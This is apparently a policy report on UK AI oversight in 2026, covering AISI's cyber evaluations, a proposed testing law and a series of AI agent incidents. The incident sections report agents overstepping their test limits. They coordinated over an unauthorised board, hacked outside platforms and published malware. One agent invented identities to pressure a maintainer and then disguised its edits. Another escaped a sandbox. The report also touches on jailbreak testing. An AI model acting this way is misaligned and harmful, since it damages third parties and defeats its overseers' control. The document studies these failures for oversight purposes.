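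The UK already depended on the United States for access to some advanced models before anyone proposed to enforce a testing law. In July 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons committee that later wrote *Guardrails for growth*, said that the United States had delayed British access to some of these models in recent weeks. According to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the UK should secure supplies of essential technology, find more suppliers and make itself useful enough to gain leverage over them. He named chip design and trust and safety among the areas where the UK could do this.

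Reynolds's argument is strongest against a law that would slow development. A duty to submit a model for testing delays a release only for as long as the test takes, and several companies already accept that delay. However, a company that accepts a few weeks of voluntary testing may be less willing to accept legal penalties if something goes wrong.

Some critics also worry that compulsory testing could harm AISI's relationship with the companies. A law could require companies to hand over the model and perhaps the documents, but a company that expected AISI to use its answers as evidence against it might have lawyers write them. This risk is serious, but its size is unknown because the UK has not tried compulsory testing. But companies in other regulated industries often cooperate with inspectors, partly because the inspectors have legal powers.

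Lord Young made a different complaint, that red tape would favour established companies with compliance departments over "scrappy upstarts". This applies to some extent to Lord Holmes's bill, which would have covered every business using AI, however small, but very little to Labour's original plan, which targeted a handful of the world's largest AI developers.

### Evidence on delayed releases

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, tried to measure how often companies had released models late in Europe or withheld them. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI compared when each became available in the United States, the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any gap.

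| Finding | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, relative to the US | 7% | 11% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 15% | About 26% |
| Delay to the highest-ranked model of the day | None | 71 days, for one model's web app |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

Seven per cent of 375 is about 26 releases over eight years. A minor update counts the same as a major new model, so the percentage is a poor measure of how much Britain lost. A model's ranking matters more for cyber security, because defenders mostly want the best model available. GovAI used an index that combines results from many tests, compiled by the research group Epoch AI, and found that the UK had never waited for the top-ranked model.

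GovAI identified 68 cases of delay or non-release across the EU and the UK, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. This is weaker evidence for Reynolds and Smith than the total suggests, because the main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, made the same distinction when the study came out in June. Smith quoted the 7 per cent as evidence that regulatory friction was already delaying British access, but did not mention that data protection was the main cause.

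The study doesn't show what a testing law would do, since the UK had none during those eight years. The EU's AI Act is the nearest comparison, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any model. But its rules for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study ended. Companies may react differently once a regulator can fine them.

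There are other reasons for caution. Companies do not always explain delays honestly, and they may prefer to blame regulation when a product is not ready. The researchers had only public information, and the report was not formally peer reviewed. It covered only four American companies, which leaves out the Chinese developers that supply many of the models anyone can download.

Still, the study shows that regulation can delay releases. Data protection law was broadly the same in the UK and the EU, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI thought this was probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If so, a British testing law with a short deadline and clear instructions would be less likely to keep models out of the UK than a vague one.

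By 2026 the main threat to British access to frontier models may have come from company restrictions and US policy. Companies had begun to offer their most capable cyber models only to selected organisations, and US export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw two models, one of them already on general release. GovAI suggested that American national security policy might have become a greater barrier to access than European regulation. Giving up on a testing law would not protect the UK from these restrictions.

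### Whether AISI should become a regulator

In October 2026 the journalist Ros Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. She wrote that it kept the UK in touch with American and Chinese progress but was "treading a delicate path".

Part of the difficulty is that people who want to establish AISI in law do not all want the same thing. Lord Tarassenko mainly worried that it might not survive. He told the Lords that AISI had been the only government body outside the United States to get Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, but that a future government with different views could repurpose or close it. His bill would have made AISI harder to abolish and required it to advise Parliament. He did not say that the bill would force companies to hand over models.

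He did want AISI's advice to have consequences. He said that once AISI was independent, it could advise on whether AI designed by other AI was safe to use or should be banned in the UK. Ministers could then act on that advice, if necessary with "Henry VIII powers", which let them change an Act of Parliament through secondary legislation. This would be quick, but peers tend to dislike such powers because they give ministers a great deal of power with little scrutiny.

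To become a regulator, AISI would need more than a new legal status. It would have to write rules, investigate breaches, impose penalties and defend its decisions in court, and its researchers are not trained for that work. Its funding is also limited. Metreweli put it at £80 million a year, compared with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion a year.

Lord Harper and Lord Markham, both Conservatives, praised AISI but preferred to leave regulation to existing bodies. Lord Harper would have supported a short law requiring those bodies to follow common principles on AI. This approach would keep AISI on good terms with developers but would not give anyone the power to demand an unreleased model.

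Cavanaugh and Camilleri wanted AISI to depend less on early access to models. They suggested that it help private testing companies grow, set requirements for testing AI used in critical infrastructure, and do more research on subjects such as tracing what AI agents have done. They warned against overstretching its technical staff. Their plan would make AISI more useful if AI developers stopped cooperating, but private testers would still need those developers' permission to examine a model before release.

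Parliament could also give AISI a legal right to test models without making it a regulator. Aviation, which Metreweli used as a comparison, already works roughly this way. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch has legal powers to obtain evidence about a crash, finds out what happened and recommends improvements, while the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces safety rules. Parliament could similarly require developers to submit models to AISI and let another body decide what to do about the results. AISI would then not have to punish the companies whose engineers it works with, though developers would probably be less open with it than they are now, because a bad result might still block a release.

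## What AISI's cyber tests found in 2025 and 2026

In late 2024 the best models AISI tested solved fewer than half of the hacking tasks it rated at apprentice level. Over the next two years AISI had to build harder tests several times because models kept reaching the top of the old ones. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network that had no deliberate weak point.

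### The position at the end of 2025

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. AISI sorted its cyber tasks into four levels by the skill and experience a person would need. In late 2023, models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9 per cent of the time. Two years later, the best models averaged 50 per cent. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which would usually require a person with more than ten years' experience.

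Models could also complete longer tasks on their own. In early 2023 they had an even chance of completing cyber tasks that would take an expert less than ten minutes, and by mid-2025 they had the same chance on tasks that would take an expert over an hour. AISI estimated that this task length was doubling about every eight months, and called that an upper bound on the doubling time, so the real pace could have been faster.

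The scores depended partly on AISI's "scaffold", the program that connects a model to its tools. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, which raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the better scaffold, the model also reached a 25 per cent success rate using about 13 per cent of the computing budget. A criminal group with good programmers could make similar improvements, so a model that scored just below a legal threshold in AISI's tests might exceed it with someone else's scaffold.

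Long attacks were still difficult for models. AISI had built a nine-stage cyber range and published results for the first three stages. Models were getting better at the easiest of these but rarely completed the other two, though four months later a model finished a whole range.

### How AISI estimates a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains how the institute calculates time horizons for hacking.

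AISI tests models on self-contained tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses, and defines each task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then records how often each model succeeds. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so AISI fits a falling S-shaped curve to each model's results and uses it to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time.

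The method comes from METR, and a simple version of the curve is p = 1 ÷ (1 + (L ÷ H)<sup>b</sup>). Here p is the chance of success, L is the length of the task, H is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has an H of 64 minutes and a b of 1. On a 16-minute task, L ÷ H is a quarter, so p is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80 per cent. This model has a time horizon of 64 minutes at 50 per cent reliability but 16 minutes at 80 per cent, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

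AISI put the 80 per cent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes, meaning that the model should succeed about 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time. The figure applies only to tasks like those AISI used.

To measure progress, AISI plots the horizons of the best models against time and fits an exponential curve. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when companies began to release "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), which reported this estimate to Parliament in September, rounded it to five months.

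With a five-month doubling time, a horizon grows by a factor of 2<sup>m/5</sup> in m months. Fifteen months contain three doublings, so 16 minutes becomes 32, then 64, then 128. The result changes a good deal with the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 15 months | 16 minutes becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.9 | 59 minutes |
| 5 months | 3 | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| 4.1 months | 3.7 | 3 hours 22 minutes |

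The 4.1 months in the last row comes from AISI's check on its own estimate. AISI repeated the calculation several times, leaving out a different model each time, and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend did not depend on any one model, but even this narrow range changes the result by more than an hour after 15 months. AISI warned against treating the curve as a prediction.

By the time AISI published this trend, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, had already done much better than a 4.7-month doubling would suggest. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because it was running out of difficult tasks. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.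 When a model passes every long task, the test gives only a lower bound on its ability.

Other researchers also found rapid growth. AISI calculated that METR's results for software engineering implied a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, estimated 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These results support AISI's, but all three groups used METR's method, which relies on human working time. If that is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model, all three estimates could be wrong in the same way.

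### How the computing budget changes the result

AISI limited each attempt in its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The limit kept results comparable over time. Without it, recent models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

Token limits hardly mattered for older models, which often got stuck however long they had. In March 2026 UK AISI reported new evidence that tests with standard limits might now understate what models could do in cyber tasks. *More compute, more capability*, which AISI published that summer, measured the effect. About 8 per cent of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80 per cent horizon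 from roughly two hours to 14.

Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones, so the budget also affected the apparent rate of progress. The trend over the previous year was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which would shorten a five-month doubling time to about three months. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test.

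The same model may have a two-hour time horizon on one test and a 14-hour horizon on another. A capability trigger based on time horizons would therefore have to specify the budget, scaffold and tasks as well as the number of hours. If it specified a small budget to keep testing cheap, it would miss what a patient attacker could do.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Real attackers have to combine many skills, so AISI also tests models on cyber ranges. In March 2026 it published a study of seven models on two ranges it had built. One, called "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The other, "Cooling Tower", also involves operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment.

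The model starts with access to the network, so a range does not test whether it could break in. AISI counts the steps the model completes before it finishes or reaches the token limit, which is up to 100 million. AISI usually runs the test ten times, then reports the average number of steps and in how many runs the model completed the whole attack. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how AISI also reviews the records by hand to check that a model has not raised its score by breaking the rules.

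AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Mythos Preview's runs were more uneven than its average suggests. Its three complete runs account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 usually completed.

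A step count also doesn't show why a model stopped. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office IT part of the range, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The model also succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed any of these tasks before April 2025.

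A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. Mythos Preview had become much better at attacking networks while Anthropic kept the same product name, so a single test before release would have missed the improvement.

### Why an undefended network is an easier target

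The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no security staff watching for intruders and lacked defensive tools that many companies use. Models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The designers had also included a route through each network, so success was always possible.

A small chance of detection at each step can make a long attack much less likely to succeed. Suppose a model could always complete a 32-step attack on the undefended range. If each step carried an independent 5 per cent chance of alerting a security team that would then shut the attacker out, the model would succeed only about 19 per cent of the time (0.95<sup>32</sup>). The 5 per cent is invented, and a real figure would depend on the defenders and on how careful the model was.

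AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access to them. This is still serious, because many organisations have weak defences. The token limit may also have led AISI to underestimate the model. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached 100 million tokens, and a well-funded attacker could have let it continue.

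### The Zero Energy result

AISI built harder ranges after April, in consultation with the NCSC. On 1 December, it reported on the hardest so far, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the range simulates the IT network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research.

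Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, and that the speed of progress had surprised AISI.

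This is stronger evidence than the earlier range results because the models had to find weaknesses that the designers had not added on purpose. The range was still a simulation, and AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer might not get the same help. AISI had not yet reported tests of other companies' models on this range.

The jump from no successes to success in every completed run also makes it harder to rely on tests for early warning. A time horizon rises gradually, at least while there are enough difficult tasks, but a model can go from failing a range to solving it reliably once it gets past one obstacle. If ministers had planned to act when a model first solved Zero Energy, they could not have judged from the previous model's score how close that was.

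Zero Energy makes the NCSC's 2025 forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 look less likely to hold, but does not disprove it, because nobody attacked a real organisation. The NCSC responded on the same day as AISI's announcement with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which said that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarised the NCSC's advice to IT teams as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates within hours.

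### What companies and officials did with the results

The NCSC's advice was for organisations that might be attacked. It is harder to find cases where AISI's results changed what a developer did.

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners working on cyber defence, under an initiative called Project Glasswing, according to Airbus Protect (2026). Anthropic itself decided to restrict the release because of the model's hacking skills. AISI had tested the model before deployment but did not say that its test had influenced Anthropic's decision.

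OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-5.5 to the public, even though it had completed The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview, three times in ten. Epoch AI noted that some sceptics argued Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, since GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its launch had not led to a catastrophe.

The sceptics have a point, but the comparison is not quite fair. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the renamed American institute that tested models with AISI in 2024, explained that testers switch off some of the safeguards on leading American models, while the public versions have them on. The absence of a catastrophe could therefore mean that the skills were less dangerous than they seemed or that the safeguards worked. Two companies had models with similar scores, and each decided for itself who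 could use its own.

AISI has had a clearer role in testing safeguards, where its staff act as attackers and look for "universal jailbreaks", methods that make a model answer many kinds of harmful request. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. Breaking one took an expert 10 minutes with a publicly known method, while breaking the other took more than seven hours and a new method.

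Several companies had added safeguards of their own choosing in the meantime, such as extra monitoring of conversations and faster repair of jailbreaks. AISI helped them find weaknesses, but it did not measure how much its own work contributed to the improvement. The comparison, which provides the best published figures on improved safeguards, also concerned requests about biological misuse rather than hacking. AISI found much less progress in other areas, and it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The claim that companies fixed many weaknesses before release therefore still depends largely on Narayan's answer to Parliament in March 2026.

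AISI needs more access for this work than a customer gets. Developers let it test versions of their models that are not on sale, with the cyber filters off, as AISI explained after an incident in its own testing in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated voluntarily, and AISI announced further partnerships with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026.

By the autumn, AISI's access to new models also depended on the US government, which had held it up in September. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". It gave no details of what the US government had done or whether it had set conditions. Given the September delay, the US government probably had to agree before the tests could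 start.

In the same announcement, Narayan told the companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He was appealing to their judgement, since he still had no legal power to stop a release.

The results may have had more effect on the government's own spending, which ministers controlled. In his September statement, Narayan cited the doubling of cyber task lengths alongside £115 million for two programmes, one on biosecurity and one to build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He also mentioned £210 million for the security of public services. It is impossible to say how much of this money was due to AISI's tests, because he was also answering questions about that summer's incidents.

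### Open-weight models

All these arrangements depend on a company keeping control of its model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how far such models were behind the most advanced models in hacking.

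AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on its ranges and on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each task. It then looked for closed models with similar scores. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. Its internal tests of open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

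The range slightly understates how far behind DeepSeek V4-Pro was. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking. The evidence from the cyber ranges was weaker than the evidence from the short tasks, because AISI had only a few ranges. However, AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them a little.

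The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full attempt at a range, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts would help with steps that the model completed occasionally, but not with steps it could never complete.

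Within days, AISI and CAISI had also tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had made it available on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. CAISI published the joint findings on 23 July.

| Model on The Last Ones | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 16 | 0 |
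| Kimi K3 (open weights planned) | 17 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview, April version (closed) | 22 | 3 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 (closed) | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code they like. The leading models achieved it for about 20 of the flaws. But Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, little more than three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

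Moonshot then released the weights, according to TechInformed. Two governments had seen the results before the planned date and had published them, but AISI had no power over the decision, which was made by Moonshot in Beijing. A British law would have had little effect, because the company could publish the files from China.

If customers use a closed model to break into computer systems, its developer can ban them, improve its filters or withdraw the model. AISI pointed out that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases a model's weights openly. People can remove the safeguards, run the model on private computers and share copies. They can also give it a better scaffold or a larger budget than the testers did, so it may prove more capable than it looked in testing, and by then nobody can recall it.

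Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once it is released, so testing it beforehand is more important. Open-weight models also limit what restrictions on closed models can achieve. Even if Britain could have kept every model like Mythos Preview off the market, attackers might have had to wait only four to seven months to download something similar. That delay is still useful, because defenders with early access to the closed models can find and repair flaws in the meantime. Its length is uncertain. AISI warned that its comparison did not show whether open-weight models would match the large improvements that closed models had made since April.

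Attackers were already using easily available models. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency linked the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software, which criminals combined with cheap, capable open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, and many victims could have protected themselves with ordinary security measures, regardless of what AISI had found in its tests of the most advanced models.

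## AI agent incidents and the government's response, July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in cyber tests attacked people and organisations unconnected to the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported an incident that summer. The government had spent nearly three years preparing for criminals and hostile states to misuse AI, but nobody had asked these agents to attack outsiders.

### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

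Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, described OpenAI's case in a letter to the AI minister, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She wrote that several agents got round the limits of their test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and that they hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026) reports that the models were taking a cyber test called ExploitGym, and that OpenAI had not yet released one of them.

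Gooding (2026) reported in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and compromised a security company. Anthropic attributed this to biased reasoning and recklessness in the model.

The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the developers' new tools were. A company may well have mixed motives for calling its product dangerous, but the theory doesn't fit AISI, which had nothing to sell and was reporting a failure of its own security.

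### What happened in AISI's test

AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It let the agents use the internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and it switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report* says that these settings were common in tests of frontier models.

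In ten of the runs, agents did things on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 broke the limits in about a fifth of its runs, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by Mythos 5.

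In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into accepting the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files, some of them harmful, directly to real people.

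The maintainer refused the code. Another member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect outside the test. It acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because a person was careful, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

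The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked, so AISI was the source of an attack on third parties for about three days without knowing it. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines.

Before publishing its account in August, AISI told GitHub about the activity, most of which took place on its platform, and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI also contacted other people affected. It planned an independent review by METR, which would matter because AISI itself had made the finding of no harm.

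### Why the model did it

AISI's first explanation was that the agents were trying to solve the challenge and kept looking for ways to do so. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had not told the agents to stay away from real people because it assumed that models trained to behave well would not need to be told.

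It was also unclear whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the test in a simulation and studying the model's reasoning. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

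This weakens the most reassuring explanation, that the model made an honest mistake about where it was. If a model can talk itself into believing that a victim is imaginary, its misbehaviour in a test may still warn of what it will do outside one, even if it misbehaved "because it knew it was a test". For that reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advised testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence. Anthropic carried out its own analysis, and *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the company considered the model's conduct severe.

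The simulations reconstructed the incident. AISI (2026) described the work as an investigation of how alignment failures had contributed to the incident, alongside weaknesses in its own security. Alignment means that a model reliably acts as people intend, including keeping to the limits they set.

### When the tester causes the incident

Researchers have to elicit a model's dangerous capabilities to study them. Testing a model with no internet access and every filter on is safe, but it reveals little about what a determined attacker could get from the model. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and admitted that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. The mistake is awkward because AISI's own measurements showed how fast the models were improving.

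The incident also exposed a gap in supervision, because no regulator was responsible for inspecting AISI's tests. AISI, which is not itself a regulator, decided how much access to give the agents, investigated what went wrong and chose when to resume. A law requiring developers to contain their models during testing would not cover an incident like this one unless it also applied to outside testers, including AISI.

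However, AISI published far more than institutions usually do after an embarrassment, including the number of runs and its own errors. This was useful to others because non-profit groups around the world had adopted AISI's testing tools, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out. The test also uncovered behaviour that a score on a cyber range would not have shown. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quoted AISI as saying that the agents showed "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours".

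AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, it announced that it had completed the first phase of its security work, with help from the NCSC, and could resume most testing. It had made three changes:

- tighter controls on internet access, which staff must now justify for each test
- monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions while a test is running
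- a review of how it designs tests, including checks that agents can solve the task in the intended way.

The pause overlapped with the White House's hold on AISI's access to new American models, so for part of September the institute had neither its most demanding cyber tests nor its usual early access. This weakened the government's main source of independent evidence about AI and hacking while ministers were deciding how to respond.

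### The written statement of 7 September

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in a written statement (HCWS314) that the incidents happened because highly capable models were "operating without sufficiently robust controls to contain them". In one case, an agent had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days.

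Narayan stressed that every incident had begun in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some agents had impossible tasks or badly configured environments. Some were told they were in a simulation and kept acting as if they were after they reached the real internet.

Narayan then made the much stronger claim that following the NCSC's existing advice on controlling agents, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He did not say whether "almost certainly" meant a probability of at least 95 per cent, as it does for intelligence analysts, and he did not show which precaution would have prevented each incident.

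The claim is believable for AISI's case, because an agent that can reach only a short list of approved websites can't invent people on GitHub, and live monitoring could have caught the activity on the first day. The claim is harder to accept for an agent that broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw, although monitoring might have caught that too.

The word "existing" also needs qualifying. AISI had described its permissive settings as common practice among testers, so leading organisations were not following what the NCSC considered good practice. The NCSC also did not publish its practical advice on deploying agents securely until August, after AISI's incident, though much of that advice may have restated older principles.

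If Narayan was right, though, two of the world's leading AI companies and the government's own specialists had all failed to take precautions that would have worked. That is usually an argument for making precautions compulsory. He made the milder proposal of considering whether to clarify or strengthen protections through NCSC guidance, a forthcoming statutory code of practice, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, which helps organisations that run important services to judge their own security.

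Narayan also wrote in the statement that in each incident the organisations affected had met the cyber security standards of their own jurisdictions. If so, meeting those standards did not stop the agents from reaching them. Stricter rules for potential victims might help, but the developers and testers were in a better position to prevent the attacks, which is a reason to place duties on developers.

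Most of the money in the statement was for defence and recovery. Besides the £210 million for public services, Narayan listed £90 million over three years to make the wider economy more resilient. The £115 million for biosecurity and incidents involving agents came from the Defence Investment Plan, and he did not say how it would be divided between the two. The NCSC was leading work on Cyber Shield, a long-term national project with industry to use AI in cyber defence.

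### Reporting an incident and stopping an agent

Onwurah had asked Narayan three days earlier what reporting requirements applied to incidents like OpenAI's, whether he thought them adequate, and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. In his statement, he identified no duty on developers to report such incidents. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without saying which ones.

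The law left OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI a great deal of freedom over what to disclose and when. In March, an MP had asked whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would capture new kinds of failure by autonomous systems, and Narayan had replied that it would make providers of essential services report more kinds of harmful incident. But the bill was not yet law, and it would not place that duty on the company running the agent. Data protection law can require an organisation to report a breach of personal data, but an agent can attack a software project without touching personal data.

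There was also no emergency power to shut an agent down. In practice, such a power depends heavily on someone reporting the agent, though the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treated the lack of compulsory incident reporting as a separate gap. A minister with such a power could not have used it on AISI's agents between 25 and 28 July, because nobody in government knew what the agents were doing, and once AISI found out, it did not need an order to stop them.

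A shutdown power would be more useful against a developer that noticed a problem and carried on, or one that disagreed with officials about how serious it was. Ministers could order a data centre in Britain to switch off a system, but the power would not reach an agent attacking British networks from computers in the United States. A mistaken order might also cut off a service that hospitals or banks relied on, so Parliament would have to decide how much evidence a minister needed and how soon a court could review the decision.

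Neither the September statement nor the measures that followed in October included such a power. The committee also wanted controls on how companies train and use models internally, with enforceable containment rules. These controls were better suited to the summer's incidents, which agents caused while the companies and AISI were still developing or testing them. Checks required only before public release would have come too late.

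### The October package

On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced a set of measures, and Narayan gave a speech at Imperial College London on the same day. The announcement included a good deal that was still under consideration. Sorted by type, with the September measures alongside, the government's response looked like this:

| Type | September statement | October package |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and preparation | £115 million for biosecurity and agent incidents; £210 million for public services; £90 million for the wider economy; Cyber Shield | Wider use of AI to find flaws in government systems; planning for serious incidents involving agents |
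| Guidance | NCSC advice on agents; possible changes to the Cyber Assessment Framework | AISI paper on best practice for developers |
| Testing | Tighter security for AISI's own tests | AISI tests of the latest models; support for AI verification, with details to follow |
| Law | The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament; a forthcoming statutory code | Possible changes to the bill and its wider regime, including on reporting incidents and near misses |

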